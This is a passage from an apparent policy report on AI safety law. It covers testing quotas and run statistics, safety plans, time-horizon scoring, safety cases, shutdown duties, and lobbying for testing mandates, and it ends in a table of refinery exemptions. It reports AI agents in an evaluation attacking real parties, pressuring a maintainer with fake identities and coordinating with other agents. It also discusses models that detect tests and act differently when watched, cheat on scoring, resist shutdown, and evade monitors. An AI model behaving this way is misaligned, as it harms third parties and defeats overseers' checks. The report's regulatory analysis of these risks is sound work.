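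The GPT-5 dates show how much the wording of such a duty matters. METR got its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR first got access four weeks (20 working days) before release, but its evaluation took only three weeks. This timetable would have met a legal requirement for 20 working days of access before release, but not one for 20 working days of testing.

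In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. To turn these promises into a legal duty, a legislature would need to specify how many people get access, for how many days, and to which models and records.

Skilled people can find a lot in a short time if they have the right access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A requirement of six person-weeks of testing wouldn't guarantee the same result, because the testers could be less skilled or the system could have fewer vulnerabilities to find.

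### How many runs support a claim

For some claims, a drafter can use the 3/*n* rule to calculate the amount of testing instead of guessing. A model that fails in a share *p* of runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure. For 95% confidence, that chance should be only 5% when *p* is the highest failure rate allowed, so the tester solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

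| Claim: the model fails less often than | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A test that allows no failures can fail models that meet the safety limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 runs, a model that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as required, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 runs. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 580,000. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a larger test that allows a few failures, provided that it sets the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand.

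The law also has to stop developers from repeating the test until they pass. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean record each time. If the developer runs the whole test 14 times, the chance of at least one clean record is 51%. The law should therefore require developers to register each test before it starts and report every result.

The same arithmetic shows that a number of days means little by itself. In the next table, a company tests for 20 working days, with computers running day and night for the full four weeks. Each run lasts eight hours. The last column gives the lowest failure rate the company could rule out if no run failed.

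| Runs at the same time | Total runs | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 1 in 280 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 84,000 | 1 in 28,000 |

All three companies would comply with a 20-day rule, although one has a hundred times as much evidence as another. A minimum number of days is still useful for work that more computers can't speed up, such as designing tests and thinking about strange results.

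### Ten runs out of 122

A real incident shows how the calculation works when failures are common. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

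If the true rate were 10 in 122, or 8.2%, a tester would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action. With only 10 runs, the chance would be about 57%, so a smaller evaluation could easily have missed the behaviour.

But the average doesn't show the large differences between models. AISI recorded 19 separate actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the 10 affected runs must have involved Mythos 5.

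| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 104 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | – |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 36 |

The 36 runs that look sufficient on average would be far too few for GPT-5.6 Sol. The clean results also don't show that the other five models are safe, because each had only about nine runs, and a model that passes all nine could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence. A legal minimum should therefore apply to each model separately. Otherwise, a developer could bring the average down by adding many runs of a harmless model.

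### When a clean record proves less

These calculations assume that runs are independent. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so the 10 affected runs provide less evidence than 10 independent ones would. The figure of 36 is an illustration, and AISI doesn't claim to know how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

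Runs can also depend on each other without any contact between agents. A developer might reach 30,000 runs by running 300 tasks 100 times each. If the model either always fails a given task or never does, the repeats add no information, and a test with no failures rules out only that the model fails on more than 1% of similar tasks. To support a claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 different tasks, chosen at random from the kind of work the model will do.

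A second assumption is that the tests resemble real use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which ordinary users can't do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. Those conditions probably made misbehavior more common, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The result can't be used to predict how often the public versions of these models would misbehave.

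Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because they may behave better when tested than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models records of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the best model could tell them apart about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

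A testing quota can show much less about a model's safety when the model recognises tests. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. The runs then support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its rate of bad behaviour, instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, they support no limit. The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises.

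An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may also attack a real website because it thinks nobody will suffer. AISI couldn't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, and the results of its analysis so far are mixed.

The European Code treats it as a form of deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and it requires evaluators to use up-to-date techniques to reduce the risk. Adding a random sample of real tasks, with protection for customers' privacy, would partly help because those runs don't have to be disguised as real use. But this evidence is available only after people have started using the model, so a developer would first have to limit the release to a small group or its own staff.

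Finally, a run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and the first alert came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic through an anonymity network. AISI then reviewed every run with automated scans and human experts. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, a tester needs about 60,000 apparently clean runs to support a claim that would take 30,000 if reviewers caught every failure. If a law requires a set number of runs but doesn't require anyone to review them, that number will overstate the evidence of safety.

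### The budget for each run

A model's score also depends on how much work it is allowed to do before the tester stops it. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a study published in March 2026, AISI had agents attack simulated computer networks under different limits. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

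A low token limit can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model needs 50 million tokens to break into a certain kind of network. If each test run stops at 10 million, the developer will record no break-ins, whether it runs the test 30 times or 30,000. Those results are useless for predicting what an attacker who pays for more tokens could do.

Repeated attempts matter in the same way. If a model has a 2% chance of finding a software flaw on each independent attempt, an attacker has an 18% chance of success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A developer that reports only the success rate per attempt would report 2% in either case.

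A performance standard for dangerous abilities should therefore include a minimum budget for each test run. The European Code requires evaluators to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, partly by adjusting how much computing the model can use during the test. For security planning, the Code also describes a group of attackers with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. A drafter could use such a description to set the testing budget, since a test that stopped each attempt after €10 of computing would poorly represent what that group could do.

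When the total amount of testing is fixed, a larger budget per run means fewer runs. The table shows a hypothetical law that requires 30 billion tokens of testing in total and lets the developer decide how to divide them.

| Tokens per run | Number of runs | Failure rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 300 | 1 in 100 |

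A few long runs are better for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. To measure how often a model misbehaves during ordinary work, a tester should use many shorter runs, each about as long as the work itself. A rule that sets only the total amount of testing wouldn't stop a developer from using short runs to look for dangerous capabilities, which short runs are the least likely to find.

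### Spending the budget on bad tests

A larger testing budget doesn't fix a faulty test. In February 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had long used to compare models. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training.

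Bad checks make a model look less able than it is, while leaked tasks make it look more able. Running the test more times would only make the wrong number more precise. SWE-bench Verified measures programming skill rather than safety, but a test of hacking ability with similarly bad checks would understate the danger. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 tasks.

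Easy tests also waste money, but the waste is harder to notice. A developer could meet a quota of 30,000 runs by asking a model simple questions in a chat window, where it can't reach the internet or run software. The model would almost certainly not attack anyone. Even with ten times as many runs, the regulator would learn nothing about how an agent behaves when it has its own computer and a difficult goal.

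The regulator or an outside evaluator should choose the tasks, keep some of them secret and replace them when they leak. Before using a test, the evaluator could check that it distinguishes between models already known to differ. For a test of dangerous behaviour, the evaluator might check that it detects misbehaviour in a version of the model deliberately trained to misbehave. The cost of this work should count towards the required budget, or companies will prefer old tests that need no preparation.

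### From a claim to a quota

A drafter setting a required amount of testing should start with the claim that the testing must support. For example, the law could require a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its agents leave their permitted scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs on tasks that the regulator selects. Each model would then need about 3,000 runs without a violation. If each run costs $200 in computing and review, the test costs about $600,000. As testing gets cheaper, the regulator could lower the permitted rate, which would increase the number of runs required.

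A rule that requires a set number of test runs and limits how many can fail is a performance standard with a minimum amount of testing. It avoids the usual weakness of a volume mandate because a developer that does the required runs but sees too many failures hasn't complied. But it works only for failures that testers can reproduce safely and often enough to count. Showing that a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause a catastrophe would take about 3 million clean runs under realistic conditions, which is more than any developer could afford.

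For those dangers, the law could reserve time for skilled people to look for problems however they choose. The European Code already expects some open-ended testing of this kind. A fixed number of days is reasonable here because nobody can calculate the right amount, but the evaluators should decide how to use them. In Gujarat, inspections that officials directed at suspected polluters were much more effective than random ones.

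The penalty for skipping a required test should be at least as large as the cost of running it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine under the Illinois Act at $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. If a state attached those fines to a duty to do 30,000 runs at $500 each, the test would cost $15 million, and a developer could save at least $12 million by skipping it and paying the fine. Making a model's release conditional on a completed test would remove that saving, because a developer that skipped the test could not sell the model.

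## Writing a direct standard for frontier developers

Direct standards address what a developer must do once it has test results, which a testing quota leaves open. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are mostly process standards, built around the developer's own safety plan. A drafter who wants to go further can set minimum requirements for the plan, set a limit on a measured result, or require the developer to show that its model is safe enough.

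### Ten topics and no pass mark

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, the use of outside assessors, responses to incidents and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could arguably cover the use of outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it sees fit.

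*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that the law specifies no standards or methods for the framework, so a weak plan can comply. But a developer can't publish a strong plan and pretend to follow it, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

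The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats the ten topics almost word for word. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, which gives the state a slightly better argument against a one-line answer. The act also creates an office, funded by the developers, that can write rules to implement the act and request more information. Large developers can't operate in New York without filing a statement with this office, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

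New York nearly had a substantive standard. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that replaced the whole text, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The new text does not include that prohibition.

A developer that follows the EU's more demanding Code of Practice must set in advance the level of risk it will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The developer still chooses the criteria, but it has to justify them to the Office, which can test the model and order changes.

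| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required plan | Ten topics | The same ten topics, in detail | Includes criteria for acceptable risk |
| Who judges whether it is good enough | The developer | The developer, though a state office can ask for more information | The developer, then the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
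| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. A 3% fine would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the fine depends on the severity of the violation and applies when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

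The two American laws also did not cover most of the events that led to the current proposals. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury or meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone usually falls outside the definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar, and Newsom asked the agencies to lower it in his September order.

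### Whether planning works

Rules that require planning can change what companies do, even without setting a required result. Around 1990, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere and estimated that the laws reduced toxic releases by about 30%. Factories in Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, didn't have to carry out their plans. The laws probably worked because managers who had to study their chemical use found waste that was costing them money.

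The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories made the cheap improvements first and then had little reason to continue. Part of the measured improvement may also come from the reporting rules. A factory that uses less than a set amount of a chemical doesn't have to report its releases, so they drop out of the data even though some pollution continues. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

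The AI laws may add less than the chemical laws did. Many factories had presumably never written such a plan, whereas the major AI developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the RAISE Act's preamble. The main change for those companies is that breaking their frameworks is now illegal. AI safety measures are also less likely to pay for themselves than cuts in a factory's chemical use, so a developer that studies its risks carefully may still decide not to spend the money.

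Inspectors can tell a working plan from paperwork by looking for decisions the plan changed. If a developer has assessed 12 models under its framework and never delayed a release, added a safeguard or repeated a test because of it, then either all 12 models were safe from the start or the framework isn't working well. The law could require developers to record every such decision. It could also protect people who know about unrecorded decisions. CalMatters lists a recommendation to extend California's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

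### Rewriting the plan

A company can also avoid breaking its plan by changing it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

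*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further, claiming that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, and "worked around" is vague. But the Anthropic and OpenAI changes both refer to competitors, which suggests that voluntary promises are hard to keep when rivals haven't made them. A standard that applied to every developer would make competition a weaker excuse for such changes.

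SB 53 allows such changes, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company's framework requires it to improve security before releasing any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability, and its new model scores 60. Releasing the model without improving security would break the framework and could cost the company up to $1 million. If the company first raises the threshold to 70, it can release the model legally and only has to publish the new framework and its justification within 30 days of the change.

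A drafter could close most of this gap by requiring the company to publish a change 30 days before it takes effect and to keep the old threshold for any model already in training. Banning every change that weakens a framework would be a mistake, because some tests become outdated and some safeguards turn out to be useless. A ban would also punish the companies that promised most. It is safer for the state to set a minimum standard and let companies revise their own plans as long as they still meet it.

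### A limit at 16 hours

A performance standard avoids the problem of timid plans, but somebody has to measure the result. METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of an AI model's ability. METR gives models tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

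In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to accept its work without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the program. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

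Suppose a law prohibited the release of models with a time horizon above 16 hours. Releasing GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under the lowest figure and illegal under the other two, although the model and its answers would be the same.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule has such a large effect. A model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes 42 honestly, cheats on 24 and fails 34. Its success rate falls 5 percentage points each time task length doubles, whichever rule the tester uses.

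| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon | Below the 16-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 42% | 5 hours | Yes |
| Leaves those runs out | 55% | 33 hours | No |
| As success | 66% | 147 hours | No |

The time horizon changes almost thirtyfold with a 24-point change in the success rate. When a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the rate greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a legal limit at that level would be at the edge of what the test can measure.

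The right scoring rule depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to limit what models can do, counting cheating as failure risks understating their capabilities, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to complete it honestly. It would also reward a developer whose model cheats more, since every cheated run lowers the score. Counting cheating as success risks overstating capabilities, because the model may be unable to complete the task honestly. If the law is meant to limit misbehaviour, the regulator should measure the cheating rate itself, which is 24% in this example.

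The legislature should therefore require the regulator to fix the scoring rule before the test. It could also specify what happens when reasonable rules give different results. For instance, a model that scores above the limit under any approved rule might need further tests before release. That would delay some models that are really below the limit, but developers couldn't avoid the tests by arguing for the most convenient rule.

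A time horizon also measures ability rather than harm. A model that can do a month of accounting without help would far exceed the limit, but a model that can only do short tasks might still help someone make a poison. The limit would make sense only if legislators were worried about long autonomous work in particular, such as AI research or a sustained cyberattack.

### Passing in the laboratory

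In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese argues that the case for performance standards rests largely on theory. How well they work in practice depends on how well the regulator can specify, measure and monitor the result it wants. A firm free to choose its own method can pick one that improves the measurement but not the result.

Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides that a car could emit and tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation. Volkswagen later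 said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The regulators' tests hadn't caught the deception. Engineers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. California's regulator and the EPA then investigated.

The European Union added a road test to address the gap between laboratory and road results. Traffic, weather and portable equipment make road measurements less precise, so the EU first allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80. A car that meets this looser limit on the road still pollutes far less than one that meets the 80-milligram limit only in the laboratory. An AI regulator could similarly set a strict limit for controlled tests and a looser one for samples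 of real use.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it or knowing about it. A law that punishes only deliberate cheating would therefore miss much of the problem. The drafter could make the developer responsible for any large gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use, whatever the cause, and reserve the heaviest penalties for developers that knew about the gap.

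### Minimum standards from the state

Most current proposals for a substantive standard would keep the developer's plan but let the government set its minimum contents. California's November recommendations take this approach and would have licensed verifiers turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News.

That last step could matter as much as the standards themselves. Suppose the state requires that an agent "rarely" leave its permitted scope. One verifier might accept a failure rate of 1 in 100, while another requires 1 in 1,000, which takes ten times as many clean runs to support. A developer that could choose its verifier would have reason to choose the first. The state should therefore set the pass mark itself or approve one procedure that all verifiers use. The SB 813 commission could do this, since the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis,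 has it write minimum compliance standards for AI assessments.

California would find little to copy in existing standards. CalMatters reports that the state's standards would refer to national and international ones, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and cover systems built for narrow tasks. It also finds no stable scientific consensus on many of the questions a standard would have to answer.

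Their review sorts the open problems into three groups: those on which experts lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where experts agree on a solution but companies haven't carried it out. A drafter could use these groups to decide what to make binding. The law can set firm requirements now for the solutions experts agree on. Where they disagree, it is better to require companies to explain their method and publish enough for others to criticise it.

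ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from August 2026, works out the idea of a minimum in more detail. It would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a framework covering five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
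- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for all of this and update them periodically.

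ARI separates two checks that American law currently treats as one. Compliance assurance means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance means checking whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance work, but the government would never delegate a judgement on adequacy. The distinction is useful because the two checks need different powers. An auditor with access to records can tell whether a company ran the 500 tests it promised, but somebody with public authority has to decide whether 500 was enough.

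The regulator could raise the minimum but never lower it. If safety science improved, it could replace a technical requirement, but it couldn't reduce the margin of safety. This rule would stop developers from weakening their commitments together. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the margin. If a new test replaces an old one, somebody has to judge whether passing the new test leaves the public as safe, and the time horizon example shows how much people could disagree about that.

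A rising minimum can also discourage improvement. Under the blueprint, if one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it from everyone. A developer therefore has a reason to keep quiet about an expensive safeguard or not to build it, but a reason to publicise one that is cheap for it and expensive for its rivals. The regulator could make developers less reluctant to build or disclose expensive safeguards by giving a developer several years before its own voluntary measures become compulsory.

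Written standards also limit the government. ARI says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It describes the criteria for such decisions as unspecified. Developers can't prepare to meet criteria they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Even people who oppose much regulation might prefer a published minimum standard to that arrangement.

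No standard will anticipate every danger, so both proposals include an emergency power. California's would let officials stop a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. ARI would make a federal order lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to extend it. This time limit gives companies more protection against careless officials, but it protects the public less if courts are slow.

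### Making the developer prove its case

A legislature can also put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted their safety case.

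In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- the model isn't able to cause a catastrophe;
- the model might be able to, but the controls around it would prevent one;
- the model could cause one despite the controls, but it would not do so;
- trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

Safety arguments get harder to check as models improve. If skilled people try hard to make a model write working attack software and fail, their tests are direct evidence that it can't. Once a model can write such software, the developer has to show that its controls would hold or that the model wouldn't misuse its ability. The model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for either claim.

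A safety case suits rare disasters better than a numerical limit because it can combine different kinds of evidence, and the inspector can challenge each step of the argument separately. But a long argument is less certain than any one of its steps. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. To be 99.9% confident in the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.98% confidence in each claim, which nobody could justify with present methods.

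Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated their task as documenting its safety. AI developers could make the same mistake by starting from a planned release date and collecting evidence that supports releasing on time.

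To reduce that risk, the regulator could pay a separate team to write the strongest possible case against release and require the developer to answer it. The law would also need a default for when the regulator and developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI's blueprint would halt further development or deployment during the disagreement. That gives the developer a strong reason to produce good evidence early, but it also gives a cautious regulator the power to stop a model indefinitely. A deadline for the regulator's decision, with a right of appeal, would limit that power.

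### One duty, written twice

The duty to be able to shut a model down is a good one to draft both ways, because part of it can be tested. Wiblin describes the Californian version as a kill switch that a company's own AI models can't compromise. A process version might read:

> A large frontier developer shall publish and follow a plan for stopping each of its frontier models. It shall name an officer responsible for the plan, rehearse the plan at least twice a year, and correct within 30 days any fault that a rehearsal reveals.

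A performance version might read:

> Within 60 minutes of an order from the agency, a large frontier developer shall stop every running copy of the named model on computers it owns or rents. The agency may test this without notice on up to 2% of running copies, which it shall select at random.

An inspector could check different things under each.

| Question for the inspector | Process version | Performance version |
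|---|---|---|
| Is somebody responsible for shutdown? | Yes, from the plan | Not covered |
| Did staff rehearse it? | Yes, from records and interviews | Not covered |
| Do copies stop within an hour? | Only if the plan sets that time and the rehearsal measures it | Yes, for the copies tested |
| Are there copies missing from the company's list? | Only by comparing the list with other records | Only by comparing the list with other records |
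| Would a model that resisted also stop? | Only if the rehearsal includes resistance | Only if the test includes resistance |
| Does the company correct faults? | Yes, within 30 days | Only if the agency tests again |

The process version would let a company comply even if it rehearsed with a six-hour target. The performance version rules that out, but a successful test doesn't prove that every copy would stop in time. If a developer runs 40,000 copies of a model, the agency can test 800. If all 800 stop in time, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of all copies would have kept running. That could still be 150 copies, and one might be enough to continue an attack.

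Testing every copy would be more convincing, but it would interrupt customers, some of whom may be using the model in a hospital or a bank. Developers regularly retire old models, so the agency could order a full test just before a model is retired. The test would show little about the company's newer models unless they used the same shutdown system.

Neither version covers a model that tries to stay running, unless the drafter adds a provision for it. The agency could have a team of testers, helped by a copy of the model, try to keep a program running after the shutdown order. The program should be harmless and sealed off from outside networks. The developer would fail the test if the program kept running, even if every ordinary copy of the model stopped within a minute. Testers who know the system might find weaknesses that no rehearsal would reveal, but their failure wouldn't prove that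 a more capable model would also fail.

The drafter can use both versions in the same duty. The one-hour limit can apply to copies on computers the developer controls, where an inspector can test it. The plan can cover situations a test can't reproduce, such as a copy that has been stolen or has moved to an outside network. The penalties could also differ. A developer might be fined for missing a rehearsal, while one that failed the one-hour test would have to pass it before releasing its next model.

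## Who lobbies for which instrument

Companies that sell an input to safety work, such as outside testing, have a stronger reason to campaign for a volume mandate than for a direct standard. A law that requires 60 days of outside testing guarantees testing companies 60 days of work, but developers can meet a limit on a measured failure rate however they like, so that limit doesn't guarantee business to any particular supplier.

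### Few winners and many payers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, even those who did nothing to help. In a large group each member's share is small, so most members leave the work to others. But a company with millions of dollars at stake will pay for a lobbyist even if its rivals contribute nothing.

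A volume mandate benefits the sellers of one product, while its cost is spread thinly through the price of something else and never appears in a government budget. Suppose five AI developers each spend $5 billion a year on research, and a law makes them give 1% of it to outside institutes. If 50 institutes split the $250 million, each gets $5 million a year. If the developers pass the cost on to 500 million customers, each customer pays 50 cents a year. Every institute would lobby to keep the law, which hardly any customer would notice.

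Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, added a second element in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and neither group had to lie or speak to the other.

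Such an alliance between campaigners and sellers can break down over the details. A campaigner who wants a result should lose interest in a mandate that doesn't produce it, but the seller still profits, and so may keep supporting the mandate after the evidence for it has weakened. A profitable mandate can still be a good one, since a company can earn money from tests that prevent accidents.

### Ethanol's changing reasons

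American ethanol makers were already producing almost 4 billion gallons a year when Congress created the fuel mandate in 2005, so an industry was ready to defend it. Supporters of the 2007 expansion also promised less imported oil and lower emissions. Some environmental groups later turned against corn ethanol, but the mandate survived.

The public case for the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) now depends on who is in power. In *RFS Set 2 a Key Component of American Energy Dominance* (2026), Growth Energy, which represents ethanol producers, uses the Trump administration's vocabulary to describe the record volumes of 2026 and 2027. It also notes that the proposal behind those volumes would have limited how much imported fuels and raw materials could count toward them. Such a limit would reserve more of the guaranteed demand for American producers, but it would help the climate only if the imports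 were dirtier than what replaced them.

A model of the fuel market suggests why domestic producers might prefer a mandate to an intensity standard. In *Multi-criteria comparison of fuel policies*, Rajagopal, Hochman and Zilberman (2012) compared the two at similar shares of biofuel and found that the intensity standard led to lower world emissions but more spending on imported fuel. They conclude that governments which choose mandates want cheaper petrol and a larger domestic biofuel industry, while those that choose emission standards care more about greenhouse gases. They infer this from the policies' effects, but legislators might have misjudged those effects or voted for other reasons.

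### Exemptions worth millions

A mandate also gives companies a reason to seek exemptions. Congress exempted all small refineries from the fuel mandate until 2011 and let them apply for more time if compliance caused "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase it didn't define. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, however large its owner is. Plants belonging to Marathon and Chevron were among those that received exemptions for 2025, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*.

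The history in EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) shows how much the meaning of hardship has changed. The totals in the table can't be added together, because EPA reconsidered some petitions after losing in court.

| Date of decision | Petitions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105, from 39 refineries | EPA denied all |
| July 2023 | 26, from 15 refineries | EPA denied all |
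| August 2025 | 175, from 38 refineries | 63 full exemptions, 77 half, 28 denied, 7 ineligible |
| 31 August 2026 | 34, from 34 refineries | 18 full exemptions, 11 half, 3 denied, 2 ineligible |

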